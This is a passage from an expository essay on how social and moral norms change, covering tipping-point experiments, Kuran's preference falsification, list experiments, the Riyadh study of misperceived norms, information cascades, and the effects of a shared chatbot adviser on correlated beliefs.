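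These figures are hard to reconcile with a universal 25%. Two thirds of half the group is a third of the group, and a third was not enough to bring the rest along. Players who disliked the opposing side more strongly were less likely to switch, which suggests that they were protecting loyalties they had brought with them. (Players in the partisan groups had also settled on their first norm faster, and fast agreement went with somewhat more resistance later.)

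For many people, clicking on the other side's victorious candidate in November 2020 was a small act of disloyalty, even in private and for money, so the link between button and identity was less trivial than Ehret and colleagues say. If reluctance to do something so small stopped a group from tipping, publicly reversing one's position on a moral question that divides the parties is likely to meet more resistance.

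### Whom a campaign persuades

A second obstacle arises when people care about the outcome to differing degrees. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) modelled this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, using female genital cutting as an example. A family may want to do what other families do, because its children will marry into them, but also have its own view of the practice. Such families are all influenced by what others do, but they switch at different thresholds, so there may be no tipping point, as in Granovetter's model. A naming game can't show this, because its players find both conventions equally good.

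The distribution also determines whom a campaign should approach. Suppose there are ten families. Three will abandon the practice once three others have, four once six others have, and three once nine others have. A campaign can persuade any three families to abandon it unconditionally. If it persuades the three most willing families, the total stays at three, because the next four are waiting for six. If it persuades the three most reluctant, the three most willing follow, bringing the total to six, and then the remaining four follow. If it persuades one family of each kind, the total stops at five.

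Campaigners often begin with sympathetic people, but in this model that is the worst way to set off further change. Reluctant people, however, may refuse to change. A field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found that the participants most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. When Efferson and colleagues added this to their simulations, most of the advantage of targeting reluctant people disappeared, and when they also let like-minded families keep to themselves, a random sample of the population worked best. The choice of target usually mattered less than people's existing attitudes. Change spread whichever families the campaign approached if most people were already open to it, and hardly spread if most were opposed.

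They also modelled people who try to match their own group and differ from another group. The population can then divide, with one group giving up a practice and the other keeping it as a sign of membership. A committed minority in one group may strengthen the old norm in the other.

Field evidence for tipping is much thinner than laboratory evidence. Efferson and colleagues say that recent research on female genital cutting found little sign that change spread beyond the people a programme had directly persuaded. As a rule of thumb, they add, a tipping point is unlikely where neighbours have long followed different practices, because conformity would probably have pushed them towards one practice already. Where everyone follows the same practice, there may be a tipping point, or people may simply want to keep the practice.

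One difficulty is telling tipping apart from other kinds of change. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) surveys interventions that act on what people value for its own sake, on their material payoffs, or on their interactions with others. If a village drops a custom after a campaign that changed its members' values, or after a subsidy that made the custom expensive to keep, conformity may have played no part. To show tipping, a researcher would have to find people who dropped the custom only because their neighbours had.

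### From a face to a moral norm

The naming game is a reasonable model of some online customs. Strangers exchange short messages, cannot see the whole group and cannot tell who has an ulterior motive. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their results to standards of civility in discussion forums, and to governments that use disguised commenters to steer conversation on social media.

The likeness to moral norms is weaker. Nobody thinks that one *ought* to call a face Mary, so in Bicchieri's terms the name is a convention. Andreoni and colleagues argue that their game does contain a norm, because at the start everyone prefers blue and so has reason to want others to choose it. This is a weak kind of "ought" that depends entirely on the pay. The pay also gives "beneficial change" a clear meaning, since the experimenters decided who would gain. In a dispute over euthanasia or blasphemy,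 people disagree partly about whether the new norm would be better.

Most of the other differences suggest that a moral norm would be harder to tip than the name of a face. The committed minority in the naming game never tired, and it faced no opponents equally committed to the old name. Nobody could identify and shun its members, and a player who followed them too early lost only 10 cents. Many people also prefer their current moral norm to its rival, and the equation for the naming game shows how quickly such a preference increases the size of the minority needed. However, a moral norm could be easier to tip in one respect, because a court ruling or a well-publicised poll reaches everybody at once, whereas players in the naming game learned about the group from one partner at a time. In the colour game, incentives that had failed on their own succeeded when a poll was added.

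The players also had little to hide. In the naming game, they had no stake in either name. In the colour game, they knew roughly how many others had come to prefer green, because the researchers had explained how preferences would change. People who disagree about a moral norm usually don't know how many others share their view, partly because some of those others hide what they think.

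## Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* in 1987 and treated the idea at greatest length in a 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he used it to explain revolutions that almost nobody foresaw, including Iran's. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Historians have since identified many causes of the revolution, and Kuran wanted to explain why such powerful causes had been so hard to see at the time.

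### What it costs to speak out

A person deciding what to say in public might consider what she would gain if her side won, what others will think of her, and how much she minds pretending. Kuran leaves the first out of his 1989 model, because one voice among millions has almost no effect on the outcome. That leaves

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and y is the one she takes in public. As in Akerlof's formula, she weighs both her reputation and her discomfort at acting against her own view. The reputation term, R, grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N shrinks as y moves away from x, because her discomfort grows.

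Together these terms give her a threshold. She publicly changes sides when so many others have done so that hiding her view harms her more than it protects her. Granovetter took thresholds as given, but in this model they can shift with what she privately wants or with how well each side can reward its supporters. The model also explains why the Shah's supporters did not all desert him once deserting was to their advantage. Those who privately liked him most had the most to lose by pretending otherwise, and some stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen.

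### Ten villagers and a Sunday rule

Suppose ten people live in a village where the shops must close on Sundays. Two think this is right, and eight would like the shops to open. Each villager gains one point of goodwill for every other villager who publicly takes the same side. If k of the other nine speak against the rule, opposing it earns k points and supporting it earns 9 − k, which is 9 − 2k more. A private opponent therefore speaks out only if hiding her view is worse for her than giving up those extra points.

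| Villager | Private attitude to the rule | Cost of hiding it | Others who must speak against the rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Against | 10 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | Against | 6 each | 2 |
| Dora | Against | 4 | 3 |
| Four others | Against | 2 each | 4 |
| Ivan | For | 5 | 8 |
| Judith | For | 12 | Never |

At first only Ada speaks against the rule, so the village seems to support it by nine to one. Then the local newsletter wrongly reports that a second villager has complained. Ben and Carla each believe that two people are now speaking out, so they do the same. The newsletter prints a correction the next day, but by then Ben and Carla can each see two real opponents, Ada and each other, so neither goes back to supporting the rule. Dora follows, and then the four who mind the rule least. Ivan still believes in Sunday closing, but he now faces eight opponents and only Judith agrees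 with him, so he says he has changed his mind. Public expression has gone from nine to one in favour of the rule to nine to one against it, although a secret ballot would have gone eight to two against it throughout.

Private attitudes can also change a great deal without any public effect. Suppose that before the newsletter came out, Ivan had turned against the rule and the four mild opponents had come to mind it as much as Dora did. Ada would still have been the only one to speak, because supporting the rule is worth seven points when there is only one dissenter. Kuran concludes that a shift in private preferences can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. This holds in his diagrams because even the most discontented citizens do better by keeping quiet, but it is too strong as a general rule. If the points Ben loses by pretending rose from 6 to 8, he would speak out unprompted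 and the rest would follow.

He also proposes a measure of how unstable a calm society is, called its revolutionary potential. This is the change in public support that a revolution would bring, minus the push needed to start it, as a share of the largest possible change. Suppose nobody openly backs the opposition. If pushing its support past 20% would carry it to 100%, the potential is 0.8. If support must be pushed past 50% and would then reach only 80%, the potential is 0.3. The two societies look equally peaceful because people are hiding the preferences that determine the measure.

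### Pretence, silence and honest mistakes

Preference falsification is something a person does, while pluralistic ignorance is a mistake people make about one another. The first often causes the second, but each can occur alone. If someone leaked the result of a secret ballot, nobody in the village would be mistaken any longer, but seven of the eight opponents might still support the rule in public, as Bicchieri's doubts about announcing the true figures suggest. If Sunday trading bored the villagers and they never talked about it, they could all wrongly assume that the others liked the rule.

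Suppose Dora privately supports Sunday trading. She is censoring herself if she changes the subject whenever it comes up, and falsifying her preference if she signs a petition to keep the shops shut. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the *spiral of silence* concerns self-censorship. People who sense that their opinion is losing support say less for fear of isolation, which makes the opinion look even weaker and silences others who share it. Sincere persuasion differs from all of these because it changes the private attitude, so the change would show up in a secret ballot.

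But over time, pretence can produce sincere belief. To pretend convincingly that they support a rule, people have to give reasons for it and keep their objections to themselves. Kuran argues that the next generation may then support the rule sincerely because nobody has told them what was wrong with it. He thinks something like this happened under communism, where many people who despised their rulers still believed in socialism and blamed its failures on corrupt leaders.

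### Eastern Europe in 1989

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed invincible because people who disliked them hid it. Fear of the police was one reason. Another was that citizens anxious to prove their loyalty joined in denouncing dissidents, including some they privately admired, which made open dissent more dangerous for everyone. Dissidents such as Václav Havel had unusually low thresholds for open opposition.

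After the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev allowed public discussion of the system's failures, more people became willing to join an opposition if one appeared, but nobody could see how many. Kuran treats Gorbachev's visit to East Berlin on 7 October 1989 as a turning point. Crowds chanted his name, and television viewers could see how widespread the discontent was and how unsure the government had become. Each demonstration encouraged a bigger one, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

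The CIA, the KGB, Havel and Gorbachev all failed to foresee the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. On Kuran's account, better intelligence would have helped them less than one might think, because the relevant facts were scattered among millions of people who had reason to conceal them. Afterwards those people could safely describe their old grievances, and some who had been content invented grievances, which made the collapse look predictable in hindsight.

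A simpler explanation is that Eastern Europeans rebelled once they no longer expected Soviet tanks. This better explains why the revolutions came in 1989 and why several governments fell within months. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes how marches in Hungary that spring and the opposition's election victory in Poland that summer encouraged the East Germans, and how students in Prague began demonstrating little more than a week after the Wall opened. Kuran's model fits these events too, since a weaker threat makes it less dangerous to desert the government, and each success makes dissent look safer in neighboring countries. But on that account Soviet policy caused much of the collapse, and hidden preferences mainly explain why it was so fast and unexpected. A review essay in The New York Review of Books adds that Poles and Catholics like to credit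 the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape. These explanations are hard to separate because each country influenced the next, which makes 1989 closer to one case than to half a dozen.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann offers another account, based on the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. She treats turnout as a signal. Onlookers infer from a large march that many people have had bad experiences of the regime, and they learn more from the presence of ordinary citizens than from that of activists, who would have marched anyway. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita isolated a similar effect in a 2010 model in which insurgents attack a government before the population decides whether to rise. He assumes that their violence cannot serve as a rallying point, so it can influence people only by revealing how strong anti-government feeling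 is.

In Kuran's 1989 model, a growing crowd makes it safer for people to express views they already hold. In Lohmann's account, the crowd can also change people's views, because it gives them evidence about the regime. A large march in Leipzig could easily have done both, and turnout figures alone cannot show how much each effect contributed.

### Was the dissent there beforehand?

Like thresholds, preference falsification is easy to attribute to people after the event, whether the public suddenly abandons its apparent consensus or keeps it. Kuran replies in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that anyone could refute him by producing a theory that accurately predicts revolutions and their timing. This is a weak test, because revolutions might be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to hidden preferences. The French sociologist François Chazel, for instance, gives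 some credit to the view that they are unpredictable because it is so uncertain whether people will mobilise at all.

Surveys from before the event are a better reply. Communist governments polled their citizens and kept the results secret. *Now out of Never* cites the Czechoslovak bulletin of such polls, which carried a reminder to researchers that it was not even for "your friends and acquaintances". Kuran also cites a 1983 article on how people in five Eastern European countries would have voted, and figures from a youth research institute in Leipzig.

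The once-secret surveys found far more doubt about socialism than people expressed in public, which suggests that the hidden dissent was real and not just claimed afterwards. But they also found considerable belief in socialist institutions, which changed little until 1985 and then fell steeply. Many East Europeans had therefore changed their minds quite recently, unlike the villagers, whose private attitudes did not change. Both sincere changes of mind and concealment contributed to the revolutions of 1989.

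### How to measure what people hide

Researchers can look for hidden opinions without waiting for a revolution to expose them. In a *list experiment*, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose that 1,000 people receive four statements on contentious but safe subjects and agree with 1.9 on average. Another 1,000 receive the same four plus a fifth, that shops should be allowed to open on Sundays, and agree with 2.5 on average. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the fifth statement. If only 45% say so when asked directly, about 15% of people are probably hiding their agreement.

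This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045, so the true figure could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The method can therefore miss small amounts of concealment, and it does not protect anyone who agrees with every statement on the list.

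With *randomised response*, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If p is the true share who agree, the share saying "yes" is 0.5 + 0.5p, so 80% "yes" answers implies that p is 60%. A "yes" doesn't show whether that person agrees, but some respondents may not trust the procedure or may refuse to say "yes" to something they reject. Researchers can also question one random group anonymously and another in front of an interviewer or neighbours, and compare the answers. Concealed views are a concern in polls on same-sex marriage and in surveys that AI developers might use to choose an alignment target.

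### What Saudi husbands thought of one another

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured private attitudes, perceived norms and behaviour in the same people. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about thirty from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in the room. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read his neighbour's screen, and the survey asked for only the last three digits of each man's phone number. The men said whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and guessed how many others in the session would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

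Of these men, 87% agreed, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session did. The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who did not see the figures, 23% chose the service, and the share was nine percentage points higher among those who did. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The other men did not respond to the figures.

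Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. The informed men were also more likely to say their wives had interviewed for one (6% compared with 1%). The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found jobs. The figures also rely on the husbands' reports, and about a quarter of the men could not be matched or did not complete the follow-up.

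A second experiment, with about 300 women, avoids that weakness. A survey company offered them a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home. In that group 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the other women, and company records show that 26% turned up there, compared with 15%.

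In the national survey of about 1,500 men, support was 82% when the researchers asked directly and 80% in a list experiment. This makes widespread lying to the researchers unlikely, although a list experiment of this size could easily miss a gap of several points. The Arab Barometer, an opinion survey, had already found 77% support among Saudi men in 2010–2011, so the husbands' attitudes were not new. Bursztyn and colleagues also measured these attitudes rather than inferring them from what happened later.

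The study is stronger evidence for pluralistic ignorance than for active pretence. Most men may have misled one another by saying nothing. Many reported that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who did discuss it often made only small mistakes. A husband who keeps his wife at home because of what the neighbours might think falsifies his preference through his conduct, but the study does not show how many men did this.

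People who support a woman's right to work may also have unstated doubts about whether she should use it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate but found markedly different patterns in answers about effects on the family. The original experiments changed what individual men and women did, but they did not test for a tipping point because they did not track whether neighbours copied the change.

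Similar mistakes occur elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues cite findings that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, and that most male students in a Kuwaiti sample supported women working but believed their religious community disapproved. Researchers tend to look for such errors where they already suspect them, so these examples don't establish how common the errors are. Correcting them also may not change behaviour as it did in Riyadh. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *shaping gender norms* calls for more research on this question before employers assume that publishing staff attitudes will have the same effect.

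### Pretence after the change

A new norm can depend on preference falsification just as an old one can. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments usually turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly their predecessors' support vanished and fear that theirs could vanish too. After 1979, Iran's new government required women to cover their hair. Millions did so unwillingly, to avoid punishment, and some wore scarves that barely met the rule.

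Milder pressure can have the same effect. A surprising election result may reveal that a recently established norm has less private support than people thought. In the village, Ivan now praises Sunday opening while privately thinking it wrong. A count of public statements would have shown one opponent of the rule before the newsletter appeared and nine afterwards, although eight people privately opposed it throughout.

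## Information cascades

In the village with the Sunday rule, people hid what they thought. A population can also come to say the same thing without anyone hiding their views, because each person takes other people's choices as evidence of what is true or right. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) say that an *information cascade* occurs when it is best for someone who has seen others' choices to copy them, whatever her own information suggests.

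*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred diners come one at a time, each with a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A comes first, and she goes to A. The second diner works out what her tip must have been. It cancels his own, so he goes by the 51% and also chooses A. He would have chosen A whichever tip he had, so the third diner learns nothing from him and faces the same choice he did. All hundred eat at A. If the second diner had followed his own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after.

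### From private signals to a cascade

Suppose people in a town decide, one after another, whether to send their old clothes to another country. The donations either help the recipients or ruin the local tailors, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private *signal*, such as a remark by a relative who lives in that country, which is right with probability p. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

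1. Nadia chooses first and follows her signal, so her choice reveals it.
2. Omar does the same as Nadia if his signal agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. If Nadia and Omar chose differently, Petra learns nothing from them and follows her own signal, as if she were first. If both donated, she donates even if her signal suggests that donating does harm. Nadia's signal cancels Petra's, and Omar's choice still counts slightly in favour of donating.
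4. Everyone after Petra knows that she would have donated anyway. Her choice tells them nothing new, so they are in her position and donate too.

Let p be 0.7, and suppose that donating really does help. Nadia and Omar both donate if both signals are right, or if only Nadia's is right and Omar's coin falls her way. The probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595. Similarly, they both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, and the process starts again with Petra. The chance that the town eventually settles into the right cascade is therefore

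0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.753

and the chance that it settles into the wrong one is about 0.247. It rarely takes long, since the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

So a town of any size does little better than Nadia alone, who is right 70% of the time. If a hundred people instead revealed their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Banerjee notes that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

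### Why a little evidence can end a cascade

After Nadia and Omar have both donated, the chance that donating helps is about 75%, given the evidence so far. It is still 75% after a thousand more people have donated, because their donations add no new evidence. A newcomer whose own signal suggests that donating doesn't help would estimate the chance at 57%.

Now a newspaper publishes a study finding that the donations do harm. Suppose such studies are right only 57% of the time, which makes this one weaker evidence than any single person's signal. It still ends the cascade, because people whose own signals agree with the study now have slightly more reason to refuse than to donate. People's choices start to reveal their signals again, and a new cascade may form in either direction.

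Occasional news of this kind helps a lot over time. For signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the right cascade without public information. The chance rises to 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. But a vague report released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the earliest choices less informative.

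Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The paper offers this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that reversed, but the growers could equally have tried the corn and disliked it, without any cascade.

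This fragility matters to the claim that some moral norms are close to a tipping point. In a threshold model, a norm would be close to one largely by coincidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades regularly leave a society near the borderline between two options, because people stop adding evidence once there is just enough to make them copy others. Their examples of shifts that they say other theories explain poorly include the reaction to unmarried couples living together, which was a scandal in the 1950s and hardly noticed by the 1980s, but they do not show that a cascade caused this change.

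### Evidence, approval and repetition

Unlike Marta in her office, Petra faces no penalty for being the odd one out. If she learned for certain that the donations did harm, she would stop at once, even if everyone else in town continued. More followers make a norm like Marta's more stable, but they don't stabilise a cascade. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily confuse a norm with a cascade, and both motives can be present in the same crowd.

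Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how informational and reputational cascades can combine. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. In an *availability cascade*, a striking event gets people talking, and the talk makes examples easier to recall and the belief they support more plausible. Some people repeat the belief because they have come to accept it, and others because they want approval or fear censure.

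In the town, this might begin with a television report about a tailor who lost his shop. Neighbours retell the story, while those who know of villages where the donations helped say nothing for fear of seeming callous. Unlike in the Sunday village, people's private attitudes change, but social pressure has already filtered the evidence they hear. One contrary study is also less likely to end the process, because anyone who cites it risks disapproval.

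Kuran and Sunstein use the name *availability entrepreneurs* for activists, officials, companies and others who try to set off such cascades. Most of their detailed cases are American scares over risks such as the chemical waste at Love Canal. But they see the same process in the rise and decline of McCarthyism, the struggle for black civil rights, feminism, the religious right, and the spread of affirmative action and opposition to it. The mechanism therefore doesn't favor one political side. They add that such campaigns may do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. However, a concept that fits all these cases may fit almost any rapid change, and listing a case doesn't show that repetition and social pressure drove it.

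### Urns and songs

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). In each round they picked one of two urns at random. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Six participants took turns looking privately at one ball and announcing which urn they thought it came from. The colour of a ball pointed to the right urn two times in three, and each correct guess earned $2. In the main version of the game, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made copying rational, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

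Participants earned nothing for agreeing with anyone, so this is good evidence that people will copy others for information alone. It is weaker evidence that they reason as the model assumes, because someone who just counted the earlier guesses would mostly have acted the same way. A sequence of six guesses is also too short to show whether cascades last.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) worked with far larger groups. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero in every world,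 so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. (Part of that increase may have come from the songs' positions on the page, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top.)

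In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order.

Salganik and colleagues call these results "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades. Participants could listen to a song before deciding, and there was no correct answer because tastes differ. Participants may have used the counts only to decide which songs to try first.

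### Can a moral signal be right?

The cascade model assumes that one answer is right for everybody and that each private signal probably points towards it. The question of which urn the experimenter picked has such an answer, but the question of whether assisted dying is permissible may not. If moral judgements express attitudes, or are true only relative to a person's own values, then a neighbour's verdict is no evidence that anyone else's is mistaken. Even people who believe in moral facts often think that each of us should work them out for ourselves. It is sensible to avoid a mushroom only because a knowledgeable friend said to, but something seems to be missing if a man thinks that eating meat is wrong and his only reason is that a clever friend thinks so. On this view, rapid changes in moral opinion come from argument or social pressure and have little to do with information cascades.

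But the model also works if there are no moral facts, provided that people *treat* one another's judgements as evidence. Someone unsure about a new norm may well reason that so many decent people can't all be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues quote the political scientist Larry Bartels, who wrote of American primary elections that "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong", and choosing a candidate is partly a moral matter. Many moral disputes also depend on factual claims that few people check for themselves, such as whether the death penalty deters murder or whether fish feel pain. Even if everyone in the town agrees that it is wrong to ruin tailors, a cascade about what the donations do would still change what they think they ought to do with their old clothes.

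The second answer is convincing for the factual premises of moral views, but neither the urn experiments nor the song experiments settle the question for moral verdicts themselves. In a better test, researchers would tell participants how well informed the earlier judges of a moral question had been. If participants copied ignorant strangers as readily as informed ones, they would be conforming rather than learning.

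### One adviser for a whole town

Suppose everyone in the town asks the same chatbot before choosing, and it is right 75% of the time on such questions, compared with 70% for a person's own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies her, even if her advantage is tiny. The chatbot has the same effect. Someone whose own signal contradicts the chatbot should still give it a 56% chance of being right, so she follows it. Each person is right slightly more often than she would be alone, but one time in four the whole town is wrong together. *Steering the Herd* (2025) adds a planner, a role that a language model could play, to the classic cascade model. Once a cascade starts in that model, the public belief stops responding to private information, so a planner who liked the crowd's choice could leave it in place.

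People who don't know about the shared source will be far too confident. If ten people with independent signals all agreed, the odds that they were right would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten are repeating the chatbot, the odds are 3 to 1, and they are still 3 to 1 when a thousand people agree. Partial dependence also matters more than one might expect. If every pair among n people has errors with correlation c, their average estimate is only as precise as that of

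n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent people. For a thousand people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten.

In an ordinary cascade, people still have private signals, which a survey could recover. Someone who always asks the chatbot first may never form a private signal. This matters little where the chatbot is right 99% of the time, as it may be on many factual questions, but there is no agreed way to measure its accuracy on a contested moral question. The example also assumes that everyone gets the same answer and accepts it. In practice, chatbots' answers vary with how people phrase a question, and people often ignore advice.

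Consulting chatbots from different companies may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. However, some agreement above chance is to be expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might share mistakes too. The questions also mostly tested knowledge and had known answers.

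Evidence on open-ended questions is more disputed. Jiang and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) asked 25 models fifty times each for a metaphor involving time and reported two main clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) repeated this with 15 newer models and found one dominant image, the river, in 80.5% of 750 answers, followed by many rarer ones. Of the twelve topics they tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers.

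Their more serious objection is that the original paper did not measure how much people's answers resemble one another. Two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original paper's threshold for strong similarity, though the paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the question remains open. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. None of this work measured whether people who use chatbots come to hold more similar moral opinions.

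An adviser may also learn from the people it advises. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a population in which each person repeatedly averages the beliefs of those she listens to with the output of an AI system, while developers keep retraining the system on what people now believe. If a(t) is the system's output and m(t) is the weighted average of beliefs in its training data, then

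a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

A low ρ means that the system follows current opinion closely. Members of a large group mostly listen to one another, so their beliefs already carry too much weight, and a fast-updating system learns those beliefs and feeds them back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when updating is too fast, essentially no weighting of the training data reliably improves learning over having no AI across a broad range of social networks. When updating is slow enough, some weightings do. Separate systems, each trained on one community or topic, improved learning in every setting the paper considered, and replacing them with a single general system made learning worse on at least one topic.

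These are theorems about a simplified society, with no data on real users, and they too assume a true answer that people are trying to find. A developer who surveyed its users every few months and retrained its chatbot on the results would be towards the fast end of the model's range of update speeds, and would struggle to tell how many of the answers had originally come from the chatbot.

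## Broadcasts and trend messages that change perceived norms

In an information cascade, people learn from one another's choices one at a time, whereas a broadcast reaches its whole audience at once. Because most listeners know that others are listening too, a broadcast can change what people do even if they already knew its content.

### When everyone already knows

Suppose a consultant finds that thirty of the forty people in Marta's office would rather leave at half past five, and mails this figure to each of the thirty at home. A free evening is worth 3 points to Marta. Each person who leaves on time will lose 10 points of reputation if fewer than twenty people do so, and none otherwise.

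Marta doesn't know who else got a letter. She thinks there is a 60% chance that all thirty did, in which case they will all leave, and a 40% chance that hardly anyone else did. Her expected loss from leaving is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, which is more than the evening is worth, so she stays.

The next day Marta sees all thirty names on the mailing list. But she assumes that her colleagues haven't seen the list, so she expects each of them to make the same calculation she made yesterday and stay. She therefore stays too. Even if all thirty had secretly looked at the list, each would reason as Marta does. Nobody would go home, although they would all know the figure and know that the others knew it.

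Then the consultant reads out the figure at a staff meeting. It is now *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Marta no longer has to worry that her colleagues will stay because they are unsure what the others have heard. They can now coordinate and all leave together, as the poll allowed players to coordinate in the colour game, but they may still expect one another to ignore the announcement.

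The political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea to explain public ceremonies in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*. People watching a coronation can see one another watching, even though they may learn nothing new about who rules them. Chwe similarly argues that advertising during the Super Bowl helps a company whose product is worth buying only if other people buy it too, because viewers know that millions of others are seeing the same advertisement.

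A broadcast about a moral norm can change behaviour by persuading each listener separately or by changing what listeners expect of one another. Ordinary broadcasts do both at once, so a change in behaviour afterwards doesn't show which was responsible.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

Radio broadcasts encouraged the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which killed more than a tenth of the population, including three quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later the charity LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. In it, two fictional communities quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. Censorship kept the show from mentioning Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was plain. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, and other characters speak out against leaders who want violence.

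Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested *New Dawn* in twelve communities matched in pairs. She randomly chose one community in each pair to hear the programme, while the other heard a soap opera about AIDS and reproductive health. Researchers invited forty adults from each community, 480 in all, to meet once a month for a year and hear four 20-minute episodes each time. At the end of the year, researchers interviewed them individually and in groups.

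*New Dawn* hardly changed its listeners' personal beliefs. It taught that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that traumatised people can recover. Listeners were no more likely than the control group to believe the first two, and slightly less likely to believe the third.

Their answers about how people should behave did differ. Paluck estimated that, for someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising her children to marry within their own group, a year of *New Dawn* lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

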